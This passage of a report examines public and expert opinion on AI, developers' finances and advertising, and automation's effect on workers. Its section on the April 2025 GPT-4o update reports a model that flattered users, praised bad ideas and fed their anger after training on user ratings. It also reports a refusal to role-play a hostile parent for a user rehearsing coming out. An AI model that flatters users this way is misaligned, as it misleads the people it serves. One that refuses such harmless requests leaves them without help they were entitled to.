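The two groups disagree mainly about what will happen. Their answers are nearly the same on the last two rows, which come closest to measuring what people want. In the first section's terms, the groups hold different beliefs and expect different shares of the gains, but there is much less evidence that their goals differ.

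Experts may be more hopeful because they know more about AI, or because they have good jobs in a booming field. Pew's figures can't separate these explanations, since the people who know most about AI largely make their living from it. One small piece of evidence for the first explanation is that experts were almost twice as likely as the public to predict job losses for truck drivers. That would be surprising if they were just promoting their own industry.

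Pew found its experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so many of them work at universities and few can decide what a frontier developer builds. Even among those at private companies, 39 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60 percent of those at universities. Pew's percentages imply that about three quarters of the experts were men, who are more optimistic about AI than women. This only partly explains the gap between experts and the public, since 36 percent of the women experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 12 percent of women in general.

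The experts' answers are now two years old. The public has remained pessimistic since then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years, while 42 percent expected a negative one. Experts' views may have changed more. By September 2026, even some leaders of frontier developers were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, which brings their stated position on speed closer to the public's.

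*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a smaller survey of 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public. Loakman and Lin asked both groups whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent. Only 4 percent of the public were in favour, compared with 31 percent of practitioners. Loakman and Lin treat this as a question about copyrighted work, but the wording doesn't mention copyright, so some respondents may have been thinking of their privacy.

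Loakman and Lin recruited volunteers through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people swap survey answers, and most respondents were European. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey, and the results suggest that they did. Among members of the public in this sample, 77 percent expected AI to have a bad effect on society in the long run, compared with 40 percent in Pew's representative sample of Americans in February 2026. Pew offered more noncommittal answers, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. The share of the public that objects to training without consent may therefore be well below the 90 percent who objected in this survey.

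More surprisingly, 64 percent of the practitioners objected too. Loakman and Lin say that most large-scale training uses text and images that companies collect in bulk with little regard for licences. Among the practitioners who replied, academics outnumbered industry professionals by about two to one, so the result doesn't show what staff at OpenAI or Google think. But it does suggest that a company's practice can differ from what many people in its field consider right.

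### How people want AI to behave

Besides the pace of AI development, users care about how AI treats them, and they often disagree about how it should. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people across 75 countries wrote a few sentences instructing an AI model how to behave. All were English speakers who do paid tasks online, and they answered in 2023, when models made more mistakes than they do now.

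Truthfulness was requested by 49 percent of participants. Fewer than a quarter asked for any other quality, including 23 percent who wanted the model to be caring or friendly, 22 percent who wanted it to be useful and 21 percent who wanted it to keep people safe. People also meant different things by "truthful". Some wanted the consensus of experts, with sources. Others wanted to see all sides and make up their own minds, and a few wanted unpopular views without what they called censorship. A model that satisfied the first group on a question like vaccine safety would annoy those who wanted unpopular views.

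People were divided over whether AI should seem human. Of the 229 who raised it, 131 were in favour, 76 were against and the rest were undecided. One person wanted to feel as if they were talking to somebody real, while another found the idea "very creepy". People also disagreed about the rules that make a model refuse some requests, with 106 in favour and 38 against. One respondent had wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, but the model refused to play the parent.

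Developers can let each user choose how chatty an assistant is, because one person's choice doesn't harm anyone who prefers a terse one. Disagreements about what a model should refuse are harder to settle. If anyone can switch off the rules and have a model explain how to make a weapon, other people bear a risk they didn't choose. This is one reason that giving every user what they ask for, which is roughly what a "personal AGI" promises, isn't enough to serve the public.

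Hardly any of the 1,500 people in PRISM asked for a more powerful AI. Six wanted it to be capable, ambitious or intelligent, and one wanted it to be autonomous. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) compared how 376 people prioritized six qualities of a well-functioning AI, and agency also ranked low. OpenAI's Charter, however, includes high autonomy in its definition of AGI. The contrast is loose, because people writing instructions for a chatbot may take its abilities for granted, and Lau's six qualities came from AI-written text.

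People's choices in the moment can also conflict with what they say they want. Developers commonly train chatbots by having people pick the better of two or more answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations, found 12 answers that contained factual claims, and found at least one error in nine of them. In two cases, the user had preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how a company could follow its users' choices and end up with a model that is less truthful than those users asked for.

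### Why worried people use AI anyway

People use AI far more than their worries would suggest. A 2025 study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and academic economists counted about 700 million weekly users that July, roughly a tenth of the world's adults according to Loakman and Lin. Most conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, and more than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work, so employers weren't requiring most of this use. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its product is popular, but independent surveys also find heavy use. In Pew's February survey, 49 percent of US adults used chatbots, about a quarter of adults used them every day, and a fifth used them for medical advice.

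Many people who use chatbots seem to find them useful without enjoying them much or feeling happier for having them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 61 percent of users thought chatbots helped their productivity and 9 percent thought they hurt it, but 74 percent saw no effect on their happiness. Only 36 percent enjoyed using chatbots a great deal or a fair amount.

The heaviest users of AI are among the most worried about it, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the worry. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet adults under 30 are the most likely of any age group to expect AI to harm society. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in June 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that Americans were using AI more while thinking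 worse of it.

A person can use AI and worry about it without contradiction. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher quoted in the Los Angeles Times, uses AI to write assignments but is deeply concerned about what it does to children. People also distinguish between a tool that helps them and a system that makes decisions about them. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

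Giving up AI also achieves very little for the person who does it. Suppose a translator thinks AI is moving too fast and will ruin her trade. If she stops using it, she loses an hour a day relative to competitors who keep using it, and the companies develop their next models at the same speed. She does better to use the tool and vote for someone who will slow AI development. Her subscription shows what she prefers now that AI exists, not whether she wanted companies to build it this quickly. Millions of people in her position would produce the usage figures we see.

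Some AI use involves hardly any choice. Six in ten Americans, for example, read the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results. A developer's usage data also leaves out the half of adults who don't use chatbots. Six in ten of these non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and only 5 percent thought it highly likely that they would start within a year. AI may still affect their jobs and safety, but a company that studied only its users wouldn't learn what they want.

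### How far to trust the polls

Some of the best-known polls come from organisations with a cause. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants tighter control of AI, paid for a YouGov survey in which 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, Vox reported. Three years later, pollsters without a stake in the answer found majorities of 63 and 64 percent who thought AI was moving too fast. The questions differ, so the figures aren't a trend, but the public caution that the think tank reported was evidently real.

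A sponsor can also influence answers through the order of the questions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. The report presents people's views on risks, timelines and probabilities before their overall position on advanced AI. If interviewers asked the questions in that order, respondents had been thinking about danger for several minutes before they gave their overall position. Companies' figures on how many people love their products deserve the same suspicion.

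Small differences between polls mean very little. In early May 2026, YouGov found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, with a slightly different question, only Democrats reached that figure, so the national result must have been several points lower. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three weeks. But no ordinary difference in wording would reverse a lead of 64 percent to 8 percent.

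People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Pew recruits its panel by writing to random addresses, but after refusals and dropouts its cumulative response rate in February was 3 percent. It adjusts the results to match the population on age, education, party and much else, but it can't adjust for whatever makes someone willing to answer surveys. YouGov, which recruits volunteers online, gets similar results on the pace of AI development, which is reassuring unless both groups differ from the public in the same direction.

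The objection developers are most likely to raise is that the public knows little about AI and might worry less if it understood more. In February, 48 percent of Americans had heard a lot about AI and another 48 percent only a little. Across Pew's 25 countries, people with less education and those who use the internet less often were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. But young Americans have become more worried while using AI more, and the experts, who understand it best, want about as much regulation and personal control as everyone else. A better test would be to let a random group of citizens question developers and critics for a few days, and to ask the citizens the same survey questions before and after. If they became more hopeful about jobs and medicine but still wanted companies to slow down, developers could no longer attribute the public's caution to ignorance.

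## How the need for revenue shapes what is built

Even a developer that agreed with the public about everything would need money to train its models. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than donors have been willing to fund, so developers turn to investors. Investors expect a profit, so a developer that wants their money has to favour products and customers that make a profit look likely. As a result, developers may build something other than what the public would have chosen, even if they and their investors sincerely want AI to benefit humanity.

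### From computers to customers

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because the company had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. In the first half of that year its revenue was $16.29 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and it spent $8.95 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down the computing bill by use, using some estimates.

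| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

About two thirds of the bill went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Much of that money pays for models that don't generate revenue yet, and Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance.

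Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion in future purchases, of which $70 billion falls due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that rate, the commitments equal roughly 13 years of revenue.

Anthropic could get out of some of these commitments. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that from 2027 Anthropic can cancel its deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice, whereas a $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036. The Los Angeles Times counted roughly $500 billion of commitments as non-cancellable, but that includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX, so the amount Anthropic can't cancel may be smaller.

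Anthropic has bills that run for ten years, but its income is less secure. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue depended on how much customers used its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026). Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue over nine months, and many customers can stop spending at any time. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to build whatever its biggest customers will pay for soon.

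Investors cover the gap between what a developer spends now and what it hopes to earn later. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC put in another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). These six make chips or rent out computing power, so they can profit when AI developers buy more of either, even if the purchase turns out badly for the developer. Amazon, which has Anthropic as a major customer for its chips and cloud computing, likewise agreed to provide the developer with up to $15 billion in financing, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026).

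Ordinary shareholders need Anthropic itself to make money. Its opening share price valued it at about $2 trillion. A modest return of 5 percent a year on that sum would require annual profits of $100 billion. Over the first nine months of 2026, it made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion. Its net loss was $104 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Shareholders can't remove the founders, who keep 50.1 percent of the votes, but they can sell their shares and make it harder for the company to raise money again.

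The need for revenue isn't urgent yet. Mowshowitz points out that before the share sale Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, which he takes to mean the company has spent very little.

OpenAI is in a tighter financial position, although its figures are less certain because it hasn't published a filing like Anthropic's. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives audited results for 2025 that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the *Financial Times* verified. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI would use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027.

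At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI had committed to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, and had recently cut the size of its latest funding round. It was also preparing models for markets such as cybersecurity and planning to show more advertisements in ChatGPT. The shortfall gave OpenAI another reason to pursue these plans, though it didn't necessarily cause them, since the company had been expanding its advertising all year.

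Large businesses that spend at least $100,000 a year supplied 74 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026), and they included all ten of the largest American companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that around 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the past year. Ten thousand village clinics paying $20 a month each would bring in $2.4 million a year, less than a quarter of what one of those customers spends.

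The same model might help a bank and a clinic equally well, so building for one can also serve the other. But Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it has, so serving one can leave less for another. Engineers who have to choose between a feature for banks and a feature for clinics also have a reason to favor whichever will bring in more money for next year's computers.

### Private and social value

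A product's private value is what it earns for its maker, while its social value is what it is worth to everyone, including people who never buy it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has one free team and two product ideas. Product A would help health ministries in poor countries spot drug-resistant infections early. It is worth 100 to society but would earn its maker only 2, because the ministries have little money and most of the benefit goes to people who never catch the infection. Product B writes sales emails. It is worth 20 to society, after subtracting the time people waste on unwanted messages, and would earn its maker 10. The developer builds B because it earns more, and society gets 80 less than it would have from A.

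Product B still does more good than harm, and people at the company can choose it without being greedy. If the company needs 10 to pay for its computers, even people who want to build Product A may vote for B.

The developer makes the wrong choice because it keeps only 2 percent of A's value but half of B's. If it kept 2 percent of both, A would earn 2, B would earn 0.4, and the developer would build A. A company can therefore keep very little of the value it creates and still choose the right products, as long as it keeps about the same share of each.

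In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on American businesses to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

If AI follows the same pattern, its users will gain far more than its developers, and a developer's huge profits would be a sign of much larger benefits to everybody else. But receiving only a small share of the value gives companies a weak reason to innovate. If a product costs 5 to develop, is worth 100 to society and earns its developer 2, a company that needs a profit won't build it, even though society would be better off by 95.

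Nordhaus's figure is an average across half a century of American business, so it doesn't show the differences between products that lead the developer to choose B. It also measures productivity gains and leaves out harms to bystanders. AI developers might keep more than 2.2 percent if only a few of them can afford to compete, or less if they keep cutting prices to win customers.

Companies struggle to charge for safety research. If a developer publishes a reliable way to detect deceptive models, its rivals can use the method for free. Developers still publish such research, so either revenue isn't their only aim or they think the boost to their reputation justifies giving the work away.

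Someone else can also pay. If a foundation offered the developer 9 for building Product A, A would bring in 11, more than B. Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, could afford to let DeepMind give away AlphaFold's predictions. Advertising can also pay for a chatbot that its users can't afford, but then the company has to please advertisers too.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Altman once described advertising as a "last resort", according to Storyboard18 (2026). When he announced in January 2026 that ChatGPT would show ads, he cited the immense cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who don't want to pay.

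PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI had postponed advertising a month earlier, in December 2025, along with AI agents for health and shopping. The company had declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT itself. That decision is consistent with putting users first, but also with fear of losing them to a competitor.

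The ads appear only on ChatGPT's free plan and a cheap plan called Go. OpenAI promises to label them, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and never let them influence those answers. Free users can turn the ads off if they accept a lower daily message limit.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its revenue at $1 billion a year by the end of August, less than 200 days after launch. By late October OpenAI was extending it to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. On Cyber Monday, a peak day for online shopping, ad sales reached an annual rate of $3 billion. Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* reports that OpenAI's finance chief warned against making too much of a single day. Less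 than a month earlier, the rate had been $2 billion, which is about 4 percent of OpenAI's revenue and less than $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business, and the company would risk a lot by corrupting ChatGPT's answers to serve advertisers. To make advertising a large part, OpenAI needs more conversations where ads can appear, especially about things people might buy. Keeping advertisers out of the answers doesn't remove this incentive. A chatbot could give honest advice about mattresses and still end every reply with a question that keeps the user talking.

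Users also can't check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process, users can't tell whether a response subtly favours one product. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that its early trial had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. This is mild reassurance that the advertisements aren't very annoying, but trust would also stay high if the answers were biased in a way nobody noticed.

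Outside researchers could run a better test. They could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising, using both free accounts and paid accounts without advertisements, and count how often it recommends the brand. If the brand were recommended more often only in the free accounts, that would suggest that advertising had influenced the recommendations.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* describes OpenAI's trials with two outside firms that verify where advertisements appear, along with controls meant to keep advertisements out of sensitive or emotionally vulnerable conversations. These measures protect users from seeing an advertisement at a bad moment and brands from appearing beside something embarrassing, but they don't test whether ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers.

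Advertising solves part of the problem of charging for AI, which is that some people can't pay. OpenAI is extending advertising to Nigeria, Bangladesh and Pakistan, where many people can't afford a subscription at American prices. A student who learns algebra with free ChatGPT may benefit far more than the advertisements harm her. But advertisers will usually pay less to reach poor people, so OpenAI has less reason to design the product around their needs.

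MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* (2026) notes that Anthropic has focused on sources of revenue other than advertising. This spares its users the conflict that advertising creates, but it isn't much evidence of better motives, because a company that gets most of its money from large businesses gives up little by not selling ads.

### Flattery and the April 2025 update

Even a chatbot that carries no advertising can please its users at the expense of their interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people excessively, praising terrible business ideas and encouraging their anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

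OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of the cause. Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new score had weakened the effect of an existing score that had limited flattery.

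The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its launch process, and it released the update because the other results were good. It later said this was the wrong decision.

The update looks more like a mistake than a plan to exploit anyone. OpenAI withdrew it quickly and explained what had gone wrong. But the mistake came from using users' approval as a measure of quality, which is tempting for any company whose income depends on people coming back. The flattery was crude enough for users to mock it online, but a model only slightly more flattering than its predecessor might have passed the same tests and stayed in use for years.

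When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more reserved GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, some because they missed the older model's warmth. Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026. Restoring the model gave those users what they said they wanted and kept their subscriptions. The complaints and sales figures don't show whether having it back was good for them.

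### AGI as $100 billion in profit

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also tied the definition of AGI to revenue. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached AGI. If AGI had meant just a very capable system, OpenAI's board could have announced one and cut off its largest investor. In December 2024, *The Information* reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

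The test worked much like a repayment clause, because it let Microsoft keep its access until OpenAI could pay what it owed. It is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI thought AGI was, but it meant that Microsoft's rights over the technology would last until the technology could make enough money. A system that cured diseases but earned nothing would not have ended those rights. OpenAI was a long way from meeting the test in 2025, when it had an operating loss of nearly $21 billion.

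The companies replaced this arrangement in October 2025. The new terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then, and required an independent panel of experts to confirm any claim that it had. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again, so that these payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of technical progress. OpenAI now has much less financial reason to announce AGI early, and Microsoft has less reason to dispute such an announcement.

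### What the revenue pays for

Developers can reply that revenue is a good guide to what helps people, since customers rarely keep paying for something useless. Based on a retention figure reported by Financial Express, Anthropic's existing customers are spending about nine times what they did a year earlier, and most of them pay by use and could stop. Anthropic also says that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, without reducing the company's profit margins. The company's interest and its customers' interest therefore coincided in this case, even though a company that charges by use might seem to gain from making each task expensive.

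The Los Angeles Times reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told clients in October 2026 that AI had produced no financial payoff for American companies outside the technology industry. If he is right, part of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses paying for benefits they expect but have not yet seen, and they may cut back if those benefits don't arrive.

The buyer of an AI system often isn't the person who lives with the result. An employer may buy AI partly to save on wages, and a hospital chooses software that its patients never see. The businesses that buy Product B are happy with it, and their payments don't reflect the annoyance of everyone who receives its emails.

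Developers also say that revenue funds research, and at Anthropic it clearly does. After paying to serve its customers in the first half of 2026, the company had about $13.9 billion left, more than twice the $5.93 billion it spent on computing for training, research and internal use. But the $5.93 billion covers both safety work and work on the next model to sell, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing power between training, research and customers. The 64 percent of Americans who think AI is developing too fast might not consider faster research a benefit.

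Free access is a stronger argument for OpenAI than for Anthropic. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and most of them don't pay. Free use of Claude accounted for at most 7 percent of Anthropic's computing bill. Free access also brings a company future subscribers, so even a developer that cared nothing about the poor would have a commercial reason to offer it, but the people who use it benefit whatever the developer's motive.

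Having more money can also make it easier for a company to turn down revenue. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and that its stronger finances had increased its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, thinks the real test will come when benefiting the public becomes costly.

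For now Anthropic can afford to keep the promise. Its cash in September, its proceeds from the share sale and the separate $26 billion from chip and cloud companies add up to about $237 billion, while $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year. Even if it delayed a new model for six months and lost some customers, it could pay its bills. Keeping the promise will be harder later. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. That is one and a half times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's pace, so by then Anthropic will need rapid growth just to pay for computers it has already ordered.

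## Replacing workers or assisting them

A developer that needs revenue often has a reason to prefer AI that replaces workers over AI that assists them. An employer can compare the price of a system that does a whole job with the salary of the person who does it now. A system that only helps that person competes with other office software, which costs far less than a salary.

Suppose a company employs six clerks who each cost $60,000 a year. A system that did all their work would save the company $360,000 a year, so the developer could charge nearly that much. A tool that made each clerk 20 percent faster would let five clerks do the work of six. It would save one salary, so the developer could charge at most $60,000 a year, and one clerk might still lose her job.

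The tool is worth more if the company has more work than its clerks can handle, because faster clerks then bring in extra income. But a system that could do the whole job could take on the extra work too. Assistance therefore pays best when AI can't do the whole job reliably, or when a person and an AI together do better work than the AI alone. Competition between developers also weakens the link between prices and salaries. If several developers sell equally good replacements, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the system.

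OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work and Anthropic's estimate of its market both suggest that the companies have some interest in replacing workers, which is a larger market than assisting them. Anthropic also charges mostly by use, so it earns more from an agent that works all night than from an assistant that answers a few questions.

### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers, managers and governments all favour replacing workers more than they should. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson distinguishes automation, in which a machine takes over work people already do, from augmentation, in which it lets people do things they couldn't do before.

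He accepts that both automation and augmentation can raise productivity, but thinks they divide the gains differently. Automation makes workers easier to do without, so more of the gains go to the machines' owners. Augmentation makes workers more valuable, which is why an employer will pay more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth, but the trap is that people whose work nobody needed would have little power to insist on it.

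Brynjolfsson also thinks automating work creates less value in the long run than assisting workers does. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, from herding sheep to bloodletting. They would have had plenty of leisure, but far worse health and living standards than people have today, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This argument is less convincing for an AI that can invent things. The Greek machines could only repeat the work of their time, but OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do research, which produces many new goods.

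Several things may explain why people don't choose augmentation, even if it is worth more. Brynjolfsson suggests that researchers like to copy human skills because people show that the task is possible. Managers see labour as their largest cost, and find it easier to put a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process. He points out that Amazon gained far more by reinventing the bookshop than it would have by putting robot cashiers in existing ones. Companies also hesitate to train workers, who may take their new skills to a competitor.

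These reasons for a bias towards automation are plausible, but they don't show how large the bias is. Brynjolfsson was also writing before ChatGPT. He and his colleagues had examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task, but replacing a whole job looks less difficult now.

### How taxes favour machines

Taxes can make an employer replace a worker even when the worker is the cheaper choice for society. Suppose a worker would do a job for $50,000 after tax, and taxes on his wages bring the employer's cost to $70,000. An AI system that costs $60,000 and has no such tax is cheaper for the employer, even though it uses $60,000 in resources to do a job the worker would do for $50,000. Without the tax, the worker would cost $50,000 and the employer would keep him.

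Brynjolfsson compares the top US federal tax rate on wages, 37 percent in 2021, with the 20 percent rate on long-term capital gains. That comparison exaggerates the difference for company profits, which have usually been taxed at the 21 percent corporate rate first. Of $100 in profit, a shareholder who pays both taxes keeps about $63, the same as a top earner keeps from an extra $100 in salary at 37 percent. The system still favours capital, because shareholders can defer tax on their gains, heirs may never pay it, and wages are also subject to payroll taxes.

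He also imagines two businesses that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The second pays much less tax in total, mostly because it pays no salaries for the government to tax. The example shows what governments could lose from automation, but it doesn't give the owners a reason to automate.

### Lower prices and new work

AI can automate tasks that people now do, or create new tasks in which people are productive. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue that recent technology has done too much of the first and too little of the second. They blame this imbalance for stagnating demand for labour, a falling share of national income going to workers, rising inequality and slower productivity growth.

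Automation can coincide with slow productivity growth. If a machine that costs $58,000 a year replaces a worker who costs $60,000, the saving is only $2,000, so the worker loses a job and prices barely fall. A machine that cost $5,000 would displace the same worker but save $55,000, which could lower prices and leave customers with money to spend on other things.

Defenders of automation reply that it has usually worked like the second machine. When goods get cheaper, people buy more of them or spend the savings elsewhere, and both create work. Brynjolfsson himself gives the example of jet engines, which let each pilot carry far more passengers but raised demand for flights so much that the number of pilots grew. He also cites an estimate that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

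Acemoglu and Restrepo can accept this history, since they argue that new tasks have recently come too slowly. The reply is strongest if people remain better than machines at the new tasks, but an AI system that matched people across most intellectual work could presumably learn a new occupation as soon as it appeared. Even if the reply is right on average, a displaced worker may not be the person who gets the new job. Brynjolfsson notes that typical hourly pay has grown more than tenfold since 1820, but that the real wages of Americans with only a high school education fell over the forty years before he wrote.

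How far prices fall depends on how much AI raises productivity, and economists disagree about that. Fortune (2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu's models predict much smaller gains than Brynjolfsson expects. Anthropic estimates that AI could raise labour productivity by 1.8 percent a year for a decade, but by only 1 to 1.2 percent after allowing for the work of checking and correcting its output, according to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*. Over ten years, AI would add about 20 percent to output per hour at the higher rate and about 10 to 13 percent at the lower rates.

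### What workers want AI to do

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of their jobs workers wanted AI to take over. It analysed answers collected from 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The answers covered 844 tasks from a US Department of Labor database, all of which can be done on a computer.

Participants first described their work aloud, then rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they said how much they would worry about losing their job if AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed doing it. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do the whole task, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The earlier questions made people consider the drawbacks first, which probably lowered some ratings.

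When workers rated how much they wanted their tasks automated, 46.1 percent of tasks averaged above 3 out of 5. Tax preparers rated scheduling appointments 5, while editors rated writing articles and stories 1.6. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks averaged above 3. The most common reason for wanting automation, chosen in 69 percent of answers that favoured it, was to free up time for more valuable work.

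That reason assumes that the worker keeps the job. An accountant may want AI to do half her tasks so she can spend time on more interesting ones, but her employer could instead lay off half its accountants. Shao and colleagues didn't ask workers how they would feel about that. When participants described how they imagined using AI, only about 6 percent of them raised fear of replacement as a main concern. More were worried that AI would be inaccurate or unreliable.

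Workers also said how involved they should be when AI helps with a task, and in 47 of the 104 occupations they most often wanted an equal partnership. On nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. The experts judged that 16 occupations, including computer programmer and travel agent, consisted mainly of tasks that AI could do entirely on its own.

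These 52 experts were mostly academic researchers, nearly half of them PhD students, and the rest worked in industry. At least two experts rated how well current AI could do each task, and their ratings agreed only moderately. Shao and colleagues combined the experts' ratings with the workers' to sort the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers want automation | AI can do the task | Share of tasks |
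|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| Research opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% |
| Low priority | No | No | 12.6% |

### Where start-ups put their effort

To see whether investment followed workers' wishes, Shao and colleagues used companies backed by Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups. They gave descriptions of 5,156 companies to a language model, which classified 1,723 as AI companies. The model then compared each company with each task to determine whether people who do that task were among the company's intended users, so one company could match many tasks.

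Forty-one percent of the matches involved tasks that workers didn't want automated. Shao and colleagues call this a critical mismatch, but such tasks made up 44.2 percent of all the tasks, so companies choosing at random would have produced slightly more unwanted matches. The result suggests that start-ups pay little attention to workers' wishes, but not that they prefer to work against them.

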